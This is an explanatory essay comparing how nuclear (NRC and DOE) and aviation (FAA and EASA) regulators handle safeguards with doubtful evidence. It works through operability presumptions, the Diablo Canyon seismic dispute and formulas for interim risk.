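Suppose an electrical cabinet fails its original seismic calculation at a ground acceleration of 0.20 g, or 20% of gravitational acceleration. A margin assessment gives high confidence that the cabinet would survive 0.30 g. It would pass for the time being, because the newer estimate of the site's earthquake is 0.25 g. If the plant were allowed to use the old 0.20 g earthquake instead, it would be comparing a modern estimate of the cabinet's strength with an outdated estimate of the shaking.

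The strength figure also has to account for the flaw. If engineers calculated 0.30 g for a cabinet with four sound bolts and one has since cracked, they need to redo the assessment.

### Cracks and leaks

When the flaw is a crack rather than a missing test record, engineers can measure it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a code that sets acceptable crack sizes according to the material, the location and the service of the system. If a crack is too large, the code may allow engineers to show that the component is still acceptable by calculating how much load the remaining metal can carry and how far the crack will grow before the next inspection.

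The NRC does not relax these standards for the parts that hold the reactor's own cooling water. For less critical systems, it accepts several ways of assessing a crack, including some that apply only to piping at or below 200°F (93°C) and 275 pounds per square inch.

A leak in a pipe wall means a crack has gone all the way through. The NRC treats the pipe as lacking structural integrity unless an accepted method covers a crack of that depth and the plant meets all the method's conditions. The pipe must also deliver enough water for its full mission time, and the plant must check whether the leak would affect nearby equipment, because even a strong pipe could spray water into a switchboard.

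The rules are looser for the thin tubes inside some heat exchangers, because a minor leak in one tube among perhaps 1,800 would not normally stop the unit from working. One option is to calculate how long the leak would take to reach its first limit. For example, a tube might leak 2 litres an hour, with the rate rising by half a litre an hour each day. If radioactive releases would become unacceptable at 6 litres an hour and cooling would suffer at 10, the leak would reach those limits after 8 and 16 days. The plant would have to take the heat exchanger out of service before the eighth day. This calculation assumes steady growth, which may be wrong, so the NRC requires the plant to check the leak at least daily until it can justify doing so less often.

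Predicting how a crack will grow can be much harder. In October 2006, the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas reported five signs of cracking around the circumference of welds on its pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water (NRC). *Regulatory Perspective on Advanced Finite Element Flaw Growth Analysis* describes them as significantly larger than earlier signs of such cracking at similar commercial reactors.

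The discovery raised the question of whether other plants should shut down early for inspection. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, published a more detailed crack-growth analysis for nine plants, *Advanced FEA Evaluation of Growth of Postulated Circumferential PWSCC Flaws* (2007). *NRC Advanced FEA Confirmatory Project* (Csontos and Sullivan, 2007) describes the regulator's own work to check that analysis. An independent check like this is stronger than a benchmark by the plant that wants to keep running. But the NRC's chronology runs from October 2006 to August 2007, so such a check is little help to an operator who has to decide today.

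### An operator in place of an automatic system

If an automatic function is in doubt, plant staff may propose having a person perform it instead. The NRC rules this out where the automatic action protects a safety limit, such as a limit on pressure or temperature that the reactor must never exceed. Operators may still act to make the plant safe, but plant staff cannot rely on those possible actions to declare the automatic protection operable.

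For other functions, the plant has to check whether a person could do the job. The operator must be able to recognise the signal and reach the controls in time. The plant needs enough staff, and it must write procedures and train people to follow them before it relies on the substitution. Engineers also have to look for equipment quirks, such as a valve that resets itself after someone has moved it. If the controls are in a remote area, engineers must consider radiation, heat, noise and poor visibility.

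Suppose a valve that normally closes by itself within ten seconds has to be closed by hand. An operator needs one minute to recognise the alarm, four to reach the valve and three to close it. Eight minutes might be acceptable if the accident analysis allows twenty, but not if it allows five. A timed drill would test how long it takes to reach and close the valve, but would probably not reproduce the confusion of many alarms at once or a corridor full of steam.

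The NRC accepts approval of the same manual action at a similar plant as one piece of evidence that the action is reliable. This evidence seems weak on its own, because the other plant may have more staff or a shorter route to the valve. The plant must promptly stop relying on the manual action once the automatic function works again.

### Why the probability of an accident is left out

As explained earlier, the NRC keeps probabilistic risk assessment out of operability decisions. A simple calculation shows what could go wrong without this rule.

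Suppose a certain pipe break has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, and the pump motor needed to deal with it is sure to fail in the resulting steam. The chance that the plant will need the motor during the next month and find that it doesn't work is about one in 120,000. Even if that risk is small, the motor would still fail when needed. If a low chance of needing the motor were enough to make it operable, a plant could call almost any broken safeguard against a rare accident operable.

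The calculation helps engineers judge whether the plant can safely wait a month for a repair, which is what numerical risk limits are for. A component may count as available in a plant's risk calculations while being inoperable under its licence.

### Choosing a favourable method

Critics can object that this flexibility lets engineers try different methods until one gives the answer the plant's operators want. The company that does the analysis usually loses money if the reactor shuts down, and in the bolt example one defensible change to the load reversed the verdict.

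It makes sense to allow a choice of methods. A licensing calculation shows whether a component has the required margin, whereas an operability determination assesses whether it will work. Realistic data are often better for judging whether a component will work, and a plant that always had to use the most pessimistic method would shut down for many components that were strong enough.

The NRC limits the choice in several ways.

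- If a regulation or licence condition names a method for a particular purpose, the alternative analysis has to be consistent with it.
- The method must suit the component and be able to represent the effect of the flaw. Approval at a similar plant is not sufficient justification.
- The results must be in terms that match the original acceptance criteria. A plant cannot meet a radiation limit by calculating a different measure of dose.
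- A best-estimate method must not over-predict performance when compared with the licensing method.
- The plant must control the software under its quality assurance programme, with qualified people available to check the results.

The NRC also tells inspectors who review an alternative method to consult their regional office and headquarters. A plant can use such a method during the repair period without the prior approval that a permanent change of method would require. If the plant relies on assumptions outside its licensing basis, it should treat that reliance as a problem to correct in a reasonable time.

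Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Resolution of Degraded or Nonconforming Conditions* (2008), a plant that could not meet the listed criteria for pipe supports, but had found the equipment operable by another method, was to treat it as inoperable until the NRC approved that method. The 2019 chapter omits this instruction and says that plants "may" use the listed criteria, where the earlier text said "should".

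A dispute at the Diablo Canyon plant in California showed how hard it can be to settle which method is appropriate. In 2011 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported that three nearby faults could produce significantly stronger shaking than the plant's safe shutdown earthquake, according to the *Differing Professional Opinion*, a formal dissent that the NRC received in July 2013. The company wrote an operability determination for the stronger shaking, and the NRC accepted it in an inspection report as an initial basis for reasonable assurance. An inspector refused to concur because he thought the determination met neither the company's procedures nor the NRC's standard (NRC).

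The inspector, Michael Peck, found that some of the company's evaluations used methods and assumptions that the NRC did not accept, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, which supports his case. The NRC rejected his argument in 2014. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Can Take the Shakes, Say New Reports* (2014), the NRC wrote in its response that "there is more than one appropriate evaluation method". Peck replied that he had "apparently" misapplied the operability standards, but was "still not 100 percent convinced they got it right". The dispute shows that trained specialists at the same regulator could disagree about whether an analysis met the standard, but not that the plant was unsafe or that the company had chosen a method to get the result it wanted.

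The chapter's limits also apply to each method separately and do not address how many methods a plant has tried. Suppose a support is too weak and each of four methods has a one in five chance of wrongly passing it. If their errors were independent, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one would pass it. Real methods share data and assumptions, so the chance would usually be lower, but trying several methods creates the same problem as repeating a pump test. Although the NRC forbids a plant to repeat a test until the component passes, the chapter does not require the plant to disclose calculations that gave an unfavourable answer.

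Inspectors can partly fill this gap. Under the 2026 inspection procedure, the NRC expects them to consider whether a narrow focus or a non-conservative assumption has undermined the plant's case. To do this, an inspector could ask which other methods the engineers tried and why they rejected them.

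## Restricting operation first: the case against the presumption

The reactor rule relies on inspectors to notice when a plant has picked a favourable method or dismissed a doubt too quickly. Its critics argue for the opposite default, in which the operator restricts operation once the evidence for a safeguard is in doubt and lifts the restriction only after producing fresh evidence that the safeguard works. The United States already has a rule much like this for Department of Energy (DOE) nuclear facilities.

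### The Department of Energy's four steps

DOE owns laboratories, weapons plants and waste storage sites, and contractors run most of them. Each of the more hazardous nuclear facilities has a documented safety analysis, which describes the hazards, the limits of safe operation and the controls that keep the facility within those limits. DOE relies on this analysis when it permits a facility to operate.

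The federal rule 10 CFR 830.203, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, requires a contractor to take four steps when it learns that the analysis may be inadequate.

1. Put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one, until there is an evaluation of the situation.
2. Notify DOE.
3. Determine whether the problem is an "unreviewed safety question", and promptly tell DOE the result.
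4. Submit the evaluation to DOE before removing any restriction imposed in the first step.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contained the same steps. An unreviewed safety question exists if an accident could be more likely or more severe than the analysis assumed, if a new kind of accident is possible, or if the analysis may not cover the worst case. When such a question exists, DOE has to approve the solution instead of the contractor, but this doesn't mean that the facility is unsafe.

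To start the process, the contractor needs only a credible reason to think that the analysis might be wrong, but an unverified rumour is not enough. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), which is advisory, allows up to seven days to check whether new information is sound. The contractor shouldn't use that time to work out how serious the inadequacy is.

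One of the guide's examples is a safety analysis that lists three pumps at a facility that has two. Suppose they are fire pumps in a building where staff handle plutonium. The contractor might stop that work and post a fire watch, people who patrol for signs of fire. It would tell DOE about these restrictions, then have up to seven days to determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question. There probably is, since a fire could do more damage with two pumps than with three. The contractor would then have up to 30 days to submit its evaluation, and normal work could not resume until DOE approved it. The guide sets no deadline if the contractor has put the facility in a mode where the missing pump creates no hazard. To keep operating under restrictions for more than about a month, the contractor would normally need a justification for continued operation, which has a fixed end point.

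| | DOE rule | Reactor rule |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A credible reason to think the safety analysis may be inadequate | A condition that may affect a component |
| First step | Put or keep the facility in a safe condition | Judge whether the effect on the safety function is substantive |
| If the evidence is missing | Restrictions stay | The component remains operable unless the effect is substantive |
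| Regulator's part | DOE receives a notice and an evaluation every time | NRC inspectors review a sample of decisions |
| Who can settle the matter | DOE, if there is an unreviewed safety question | The senior reactor operator on shift |

The rules are closer in practice than they look in this comparison. Under DOE's guide, a "safe condition" can include continued operation if an evaluation finds that the doubtful component can still do its job and the facility still has all the equipment its operating limits require. A DOE contractor with the untested pump motor might therefore keep running too, but it would need to evaluate the motor and would have to send DOE a written case before lifting any restrictions. A reactor operator who sees no substantive effect may leave no record beyond a ticked box.

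DOE's rule doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. The contractor chooses the initial restrictions without DOE's approval, although DOE can order others. Under DOE's guide, "a strong safety or programmatic need" can be a reason for continued operation, so DOE may be judging the risk of an operation whose output it needs.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Under the reactor rule, an inspector who challenges the presumption has to supply the technical evidence. For the pump motor, the best evidence would be a steam test, but only the plant has the motor, the maintenance records and the money for a test. If nobody runs the test, the inspector loses, because the presumption puts the burden of proof on the inspector.

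The default also affects how soon anyone looks for the evidence. A plant that loses money every day under a restriction has a strong reason to test the motor quickly. Under the presumption, the plant gains little from testing soon. If the motor passes, the reactor keeps running as before, and if it fails, the plant may have to shut down. The plant must still close the gap in its files eventually, but it has no financial reason to hurry.

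Because a shutdown costs the plant's owner money, even honest engineers may find the reassuring analysis more convincing. The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio is a familiar example of this danger. Its owner won several extra weeks of operation before an inspection that led to the discovery of severe corrosion.

Critics also point out that equipment is qualified because ordinary service cannot show how it would perform in an accident. *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* (Lochbaum, 2013), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, uses two examples to show when the available evidence is good enough and when it isn't.

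In the first, a plant has missed a six-monthly test of safety equipment and cannot run the test while the reactor is operating. The equipment has always passed with ample margin, and nothing suggests that it would fail now. Lochbaum accepts that the reactor may keep operating.

In the second, workers discover a fault in the system that cools an emergency diesel generator's room. They test it in January, when it is 18°F (−8°C) outside and the equipment in the room is off. The room stays a degree or two below the limit. Lochbaum concludes that this result would probably not justify continued operation. On a 90°F (32°C) day in July, the outside air would be 72°F warmer and a running generator would add its own heat, so the January test is almost no evidence that the room would stay below the limit.

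Lochbaum does not call for a general rule of stopping first. He considers it virtually certain that NRC inspectors will review decisions to run a reactor with a known flaw, and he describes two cases in which they corrected plant staff. At Oconee in South Carolina, the staff's first answer about a problem on one reactor was wrong, and the problem also affected the other two. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the first answer did not cover every possible situation, and the inspectors' work led to a recall of the defective part from other plants. These cases are evidence that inspection works, but they also show that plant staff can wrongly clear their own equipment, and inspectors can correct such errors only in the decisions they examine.

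Restricting operation first may make an engineer hesitate to file a report that could halt a whole building. To reduce this fear, DOE's guide says that declaring a potential inadequacy should not count against a contractor, though failing to evaluate one properly may. If an audit raises many concerns at once, the contractor can agree a schedule with DOE for working through them unless there is an imminent hazard, though the guide notes that shutting down may be reasonable.

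### The dispute at Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon case, described earlier as a disagreement over methods, was also about what a plant has to prove before it may keep running. Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's lead inspector there for five years, objected to how the NRC applied the licence once it had the results of the earthquake calculations. He assumed that the calculations were all correct, and wrote in an email in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* that his dissent was "really not about seismic technical issues".

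The plant's safety documents covered three earthquakes. *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer* (Peck, 2015) lists their peak ground accelerations as 0.2 g for the Design Earthquake, 0.4 g for the Double Design Earthquake, and 0.75 g for an earthquake on the Hosgri fault. The Double Design Earthquake served as the safe shutdown earthquake. Oil company scientists discovered the Hosgri fault offshore during the plant's construction, and the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), added the Hosgri case in response to an NRC question. PG&E used less conservative assumptions for that case, including higher damping and about 20 percent less shaking applied to structures.

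Three faults, the Shoreline, Los Osos and San Luis Bay, could produce stronger shaking than the Double Design Earthquake. In 2011 PG&E found that their shaking would be weaker than in the Hosgri case and concluded that the equipment was operable.

The methods differed so much that the Double Design Earthquake (0.4 g) could produce a larger calculated stress than the much stronger Hosgri earthquake (0.75 g). For the mechanisms that move the reactor's control rods, Peck cites PG&E figures that show about twice as much stress in the Double Design Earthquake as in the Hosgri case. A component could therefore pass the Hosgri calculation and fail the one that Peck believed the licence required.

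The *Differing Professional Opinion* quotes the NRC staff's answer that ground-motion data and calculation methods must rest on the same assumptions, so using the new data in the older method would give a number with no technical justification. This is a serious point, because if the older method is unsuitable for the new data, failing it does not show that a component is weak. Peck replied that a plant unable to show compliance by an approved method must treat the equipment as inoperable until the NRC approves another method.

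The NRC's handling of the approval lends some support to Peck's complaint. In August 2011 the agency said that PG&E had to evaluate the new findings against all three earthquakes. PG&E's October 2011 determination relied on the Hosgri comparison and engineering judgement, and PG&E asked the NRC to make the Hosgri case the official safe shutdown earthquake. When NRC staff accepted the determination in February 2012, they said that a full evaluation would need NRC approval of the method. PG&E withdrew its request in October 2012, at the NRC's urging, because the request did not meet the standard for review.

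The same month, the staff concluded that shaking from the Shoreline fault was no worse than in the Hosgri case and told PG&E to add the fault to the plant's safety report as a lesser version of that case. The staff thus accepted much the same comparison without the licence amendment that PG&E had sought. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), a critic of the plant, complained that the NRC had let the plant keep operating "in violation of the central seismic requirements".

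In July 2013 Peck asked the NRC to make PG&E correct its safety analysis and to enforce the shutdown that the licence requires when necessary equipment is inoperable. Under his proposal, the reactors would stay shut until PG&E showed the equipment could withstand the higher stress or the NRC granted the necessary exemptions. He did not claim to have found equipment that would fail. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* summarises his dissent as noting no immediate or significant safety issue. His point was that nobody knew whether the equipment could withstand strong shaking from the newly assessed faults (Blood, 2014, *Regulators Reject Call for Nuke Plant Shutdown*).

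A panel of three NRC employees reviewed the dissent. The agency took 302 days to decide, against a goal of 120. The local newspaper New Times quotes the panel as concluding that the plant needed no licence amendment, because shaking from the Shoreline fault did not exceed levels already evaluated in its design and licensing. Peck appealed. Mark Satorius, the NRC's executive director for operations, rejected the appeal in September 2014, writing that Peck had defined the licensing basis too narrowly by excluding the Hosgri evaluation. The agency also found no immediate or significant safety concern.

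The result therefore depended heavily on how the licence was read. If the Hosgri method was an approved standard for other faults, PG&E had evidence that its equipment met that standard. If the method applied only to the Hosgri fault, as Peck argued, PG&E had not shown what its licence required. Peck wrote to Senator Boxer that the NRC had used the lack of immediate safety significance to justify doing nothing. He also objected that without an amendment the public had no chance of a hearing. The conclusion in New Times covers only the Shoreline fault, but Peck considered the San Luis Bay fault the most serious for the safety analysis.

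Under a strict rule like Peck's, two reactors might have stayed shut for years without anyone finding a component that would fail. Peck himself wrote that PG&E had no viable way to comply. It could not change the local geology, strengthening the plant would have required extensive work if it was possible at all, and the NRC would not accept the amendment request.

DOE's rule might have produced something in between. Under DOE's guide, new earthquake data does not count as a potential inadequacy while it is under review, but once the analysis is finished, the contractor should compare the results with the existing design. PG&E had finished its analysis by January 2011 but did not complete an operability evaluation until October. The NRC later recorded a violation because PG&E had initially failed to make one. Under DOE's timetable, a contractor in the same position would have had to produce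 an evaluation within about five or six weeks, and DOE would have had to approve it if there was an unreviewed safety question. DOE might still have let the reactors run, but it would have had to decide openly whether the Hosgri comparison was good enough.

In May 2015 the NRC's commissioners voted 3–1 to refer a Friends of the Earth petition for further review, without ruling on its demand to close the plant immediately, according to the group's *Federal ruling calls future of Diablo into question* (2015). In March 2024 Friends of the Earth and two other groups again asked for immediate closure because of earthquake risk, according to the NRC's *Petitioners Request for Comment*. The agency released its decision on that petition in July 2025. In *NRC final decisions refuse to grapple with serious seismic risk* (2025), critics of the plant told Senator Alex Padilla that the NRC, in two decisions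 that month, had abandoned a promise to evaluate earthquake risk during licence renewal.

### When stopping adds risk

The main argument against restricting operation first is that a shutdown can be dangerous too. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A day later, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 15 megawatts, or roughly half a percent. The plant needs pumps, heat exchangers and electricity to remove that heat. If the flawed safeguard is one of those pumps, or a diesel generator that powers them, the plant still needs it after shutting down.

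A shutdown also puts the plant through transients, which create more chances for equipment to fail and people to make mistakes. During a heat wave or a storm, losing a large power station can destabilise the electricity grid. The reactor normally relies on that grid to power its cooling, so a shutdown could make a blackout more likely just when the plant depends on outside electricity.

The NRC can allow for these risks by excusing a temporary breach of the licence, as mentioned earlier, which it calls enforcement discretion.

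Whether a shutdown reduces risk can depend on how long the repair takes. For the pump motor, assume again that the relevant pipe break has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a year and that the motor would certainly fail in the steam. If the shutdown itself carried a one in 200,000 chance of an equally bad accident (an invented figure), that risk would equal the risk of running with the flawed motor for about 18 days. Shutting down would therefore add risk if the repair took a week and reduce it if the repair took six months.

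This is a good argument against automatic shutdown but a weak one for presuming that the motor works. With enforcement discretion, the burden of proof stays with the plant, which has to ask for relief and convince the NRC that stopping would be worse. Peck's proposal left room for something similar, since the NRC could have granted exemptions and let the reactors run.

### Facilities that can stop cheaply

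How well restricting first works depends on the safe state available.

- A laboratory that processes plutonium can often stop work within minutes. This removes the hazards of handling the material, and the main cost is delay.
- A waste store has no comparable way to stop, because the material remains hazardous when nobody is working. If the doubt concerns the building's strength in an earthquake, staff may have to move the waste, which creates risks of its own.
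- An aircraft on the ground is already in a safe state. Keeping it there may cost the airline a great deal of money, but it adds little direct danger. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands.
- A power reactor can shut down, but it still needs cooling, and the grid loses its output.
- The operators of a dam with a doubtful spillway can lower the reservoir, but this may take weeks, and releasing water too quickly could cause flooding downstream.

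The case for restricting first is strongest for the laboratory and the parked aircraft, where stopping unnecessarily would mostly waste time and money but wrongly continuing could kill people. It is weaker for the reactor, especially if the repair would take only a few days.

Operators may also be able to restrict only the activity that depends on the doubtful safeguard. If a generator room's cooling has passed only a winter test, the plant could run in cold weather and stop before the outside temperature rises above what the evidence supports. In Lochbaum's example, though, the plant would first need to test the cooling system with the generator running.

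## Putting a number on interim risk and limiting exposure

The presumption of operability and the restrict-first rule both depend on what people should assume about a doubtful safeguard. A numerical cap avoids that question by limiting how much extra risk may build up before the repair.

### The basic formula

A weak safeguard causes harm only if something calls on it, which engineers term a demand. If demands arrive at a steady rate, the number to expect before the repair is the demand rate multiplied by the exposure time, the period in which the plant runs with the flaw. Some of those demands would defeat even a sound safeguard, so only the increase in its chance of failure counts:

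added risk = increase in probability of failure on demand × demand rate × exposure time

Suppose a flaw raises a pump's chance of failing from 0.001 to 0.01, the plant needs the pump once in ten years on average, and the repair takes 30 days. The increase is 0.009, the demand rate is 0.1 a year, and 30 days is 0.082 of a year. Multiplying these gives an added risk of about 0.00007, or roughly one chance in 14,000 that the plant will need the pump during the repair and the flaw will make it fail.

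To get the added risk of an accident, engineers multiply again by the chance that nothing else prevents the harm. If a second pump would fail one time in 50, the figure drops to about one in 700,000. If both pumps have the same flaw, the second one provides much less protection.

The formula can give the same result for an operable component and an inoperable one. A pump that is certain to fail but takes only six hours to repair also adds about 0.00007. That pump is inoperable under the reactor rule, while the weakened pump might well be operable for the whole 30 days.

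Operators can reduce the added risk by repairing the pump faster or avoiding activities that might create a demand for it. The calculation assumes a steady demand rate, which may be wrong for an AI safeguard once attackers learn of a jailbreak.

### If the failure probability is wrong by a factor of ten

The least certain number in the example is the new failure probability of 0.01. Suppose the true value could be ten times lower or higher, and the plant has agreed to limit the added risk to 0.0001 (an invented figure).

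| True chance of failure on demand | Added risk in 30 days | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | None | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 41 days |
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | Under 4 days |

The 30-day repair is acceptable on the middle estimate but takes about eight times as long as allowed on the high one. An engineer who thinks the three values are equally likely should use their average, 0.037, rather than the middle value. This gives an added risk of about 0.0003, three times the limit. The high value dominates the average, so a "best estimate" from the middle of the range can understate the risk considerably.

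### The Federal Aviation Administration's method

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, uses a longer version of the same formula for flaws in large aircraft already in service. It calls the method the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a post by a trade association for makers of replacement aircraft parts, reported in March 2025 that the FAA had released a new draft of TARAM, which would replace a policy issued in November 2011.

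The draft, FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, has two main measures. Fleet risk is the expected number of deaths across all the affected aircraft over a given period:

fleet risk = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

- F is how often the failure or other triggering event occurs per flight hour.
- U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day.
- Σ is the number of affected aircraft.
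- T is the number of days.
- CP, the conditional probability, is the chance that the event leads to a particular kind of accident.
- FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the average share of the people on board who die in that kind of accident.
- EO, the exposed occupants, is the number of people on board.

For aircraft with fewer than 150 occupants, analysts omit the last term and count "weighted events", so an accident that kills everyone on board counts as one, however small the aircraft.

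Individual risk is the chance per flight hour that a person on board dies because of the flaw:

individual risk = F × CP × FIR

Analysts calculate individual risk for flights that are more dangerous than average, for example because of how the airline has loaded the aircraft, but only if they expect at least ten such flights. They aren't supposed to combine every bad condition they can imagine.

A design error in a safeguard is present on every flight, so it has no frequency of its own. The FAA tells analysts to use the frequency of another event in the chain that leads to the accident. For a safeguard, that would naturally be the event in which it is needed. Analysts should also count only the deaths the flaw adds. If an emergency exit jams during a fire, they leave out the people who would have died even with a working exit.

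The results go to an FAA review board, which compares them with these guidelines.

| Measure | Guideline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the fleet's remaining life, with no mandatory correction | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events | Helps decide whether the flaw is a safety issue |
| Individual risk with no mandatory correction | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Helps decide whether the flaw is a safety issue |
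| Fleet risk until correction | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events | Limits the length of the correction programme |
| Fleet risk until correction, if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | 1 death, or 0.0067 weighted events | Sets a stricter limit for the first response |
| Individual risk until correction | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Above this, consider urgent action and minimise passenger flights |
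| Individual risk until correction | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Above this, no passenger flights for any period |

An invented example shows why the FAA measures both individual and fleet risk. Suppose 400 airliners have a design error in their stall warning, and each flies 8 hours a day with 180 people on board. Pilots need the warning once in 2 million flight hours, the flaw adds a one in ten chance of a crash each time, and such a crash kills 80 percent of those on board. The individual risk is one in 25 million per flight hour, which is under every individual guideline. But expected deaths across the fleet grow by about 0.023 a day and reach three after 130 days, so the airlines would have to correct the flaw within about four months to stay under the fleet limit.

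The crash in the example would kill 144 people on average, so the guideline of three expected deaths corresponds to a crash probability of about 2 percent. If the flaw had already caused one catastrophic crash, as with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, the limit would be one expected death, which would cut the time allowed to 43 days.

The FAA says these guidelines don't compel or limit action, and that the fleet figure is a maximum, not a target. Airlines should make the correction as soon as reasonably practical, considering things like parts supply and regular maintenance visits.

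The fleet limit also leaves out the risk between a flaw's discovery and the review board's decision that a correction must be mandatory, because the FAA starts counting at that decision. If an investigation of the stall warning took 60 days, the fleet would accumulate about 1.4 expected deaths, nearly half the allowance, before the count began.

### A short circuit and a cracked wing

The handbook's first worked example concerns an electronic box that controls the passenger entertainment system in a fictional 74-seat aircraft. A capacitor inside the box has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, and in one of those cases it burned through its container. The analyst judges that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrolled fire and that nine in ten such fires would end in a crash. Multiplying these probabilities by the one in nine chance of a burn-through gives a CP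 of about 0.005. Historical records give an FIR of 0.68 for an uncontrolled crash.

Over the fleet's remaining 33 years, the risk is 0.03 weighted events. This exceeds the guideline of 0.02, so the FAA would normally order a correction. Individual risk is only about one in 280 million per flight hour. The manufacturer needs a year to prepare repair kits, and the airlines then have two years to install them, so each aircraft is exposed for an average of two years. The fleet risk over that time is 0.003 weighted events, well under the limit, so some aircraft could fly with the flaw for three years.

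The one in 20 chance of a fire comes from engineering judgement. The handbook's worksheet puts the same step at one in four, although the calculation uses one in 20. With one in four, the fleet risk during the correction programme rises from 0.003 to 0.015. The three-year programme would still pass, but narrowly.

The simple formula works for parts that are equally likely to fail at any age. Metal fatigue gets worse with age, so for cracks the FAA uses a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for wear. The probability that a part has failed by age t is

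F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

where η sets the typical lifetime and β sets how steeply failures increase with age. In the handbook's second example, engineers have found three fatigue cracks in the wings of an old cargo fleet. They use a β of 4, the FAA's value for aluminium, and calculate an η of 64,180 flights. On those figures, an aircraft that has made 20,000 flights has about a 0.2 percent chance of developing accident-sized damage in its next 1,000 flights if nobody finds the crack. At 40,000 flights the chance is about 1.6 percent.

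Crews and mechanics usually find such cracks. All three in the example were found because fuel had leaked through them, and the analyst estimates that people would miss one in 20. For the older aircraft, detection reduces the chance of an accident to about one in 1,300 over the next 1,000 flights. Detection matters as much here as the strength of the wing, and the one-in-20 figure is again a judgement.

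### The European time limits

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance GM 21.A.3B(d)(4) converts an estimated accident rate into a time allowed for correction. It starts from a target for large aircraft of no more than one catastrophic accident from technical causes in 10 million flight hours. A flaw may temporarily raise an aircraft's risk above the normal level, as long as the excess uses only a small part of the aircraft's lifetime risk budget.

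| Estimated rate of catastrophe from the flaw, per flight hour | Average time allowed | Calendar equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 5 in 100 million | 3,000 hours | 12 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 2 in 10 million | 750 hours | 3 months |
| 5 in 10 million | 300 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 hours | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 hours | Return to base |

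Each row allows the same added risk of 0.00015 per aircraft, so the formula behind the table is

time allowed = 0.00015 ÷ estimated catastrophe rate

An aircraft that flew 60,000 hours at the target rate would accumulate a lifetime risk of 0.006. Dividing a quarter of that among ten separate flaws gives 0.00015 for each.

For the faulty stall warning, the catastrophe rate is 5 in 100 million per flight hour, so the table allows 3,000 hours. At 8 hours a day, that is about 375 days, nearly three times as long as under the FAA's fleet limit. The difference comes mainly from the size of the fleet. With 100 aircraft instead of 400, the FAA limit would be about 520 days, while the European limit would stay the same.

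Neither choice is obviously right. A passenger cares about the risk on one aircraft, and that doesn't depend on how many others exist. But a regulator who wants to prevent accidents has good reason to act sooner when more aircraft have the flaw.

### Repair times and emergent issues at reactors

Reactor licences have traditionally set a fixed time for repairing each type of equipment. Some American plants may now calculate the time instead, under NEI 06-09, an industry guide that the NRC has accepted. The plant uses a risk model and the present state of its equipment to estimate its core damage frequency, the yearly chance of an accident that severely damages the fuel. The allowed time ends when the added probability of core damage reaches one in 100,000, or after 30 days if that comes sooner. A separate limit, ten times stricter, covers accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive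 material early.

If a broken pump raises the core damage frequency by five in 10,000 a year, the plant reaches the limit in about seven days. If the increase is one in 10,000 a year, the calculated time is 36 days, but the 30-day maximum applies.

The method also handles several faults at once. Suppose a fault adds 2 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of core damage, and five days later a second fault raises the total increase to 8 in 10,000. By then the plant has used about a quarter of its allowance, and at the higher rate it will use the rest in just over three days. A separate fixed repair time for each fault might not account for this combined effect. For permanent changes to a fixed repair time, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177 uses a stricter figure, an added core damage probability of one in a million for each repair period.

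These calculations are consistent with the NRC's refusal to use accident probabilities in operability decisions, because the plant has already accepted that the equipment is inoperable and is working out how much time it is allowed for the repair.

The NRC also uses risk figures for its own decisions about newly discovered problems, especially those that may affect several plants. Its office instruction LIC-504, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020), responds to recommendations that congressional auditors made in 2004 after the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The auditors wanted a defined process for deciding when to shut a plant down, with standards for judging the evidence.

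NRC staff first ask whether the agency has to act immediately. The numerical guideline for immediate action is a core damage frequency of about one in 1,000 a year or more, or a large early release frequency above about one in 10,000 a year. Staff may also recommend action because several layers of protection are weak or safety margins have shrunk badly. Other listed reasons are a noticeable effect on public confidence in nuclear power and possible damage to the NRC's reputation as a regulator, though these are hard to defend as measures of danger.

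Staff then ask whether the problem is of very low safety significance. It can qualify if it raises the core damage frequency by less than one in a million per year and the large-release frequency by less than one in 10 million per year. Staff must also find that it has only minimally weakened safety margins and layers of protection. The NRC considers this check especially important for safeguards against rare events, such as flood barriers, because the rarity of the event makes almost any flaw look harmless in the calculation.

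Between those levels, staff compare options such as inspecting early or at the next planned outage. They have a month to document their decision on immediate action and three months to a year for the rest, depending on how detailed the analysis is.

The pump motor discussed earlier would fall in the middle range. It is needed after a pipe break that has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. If the motor were certain to fail and nothing else could cool the core, the flaw would raise the core damage frequency by one in 10,000 per year. This is 100 times the threshold for very low significance and a tenth of the guideline for immediate action.

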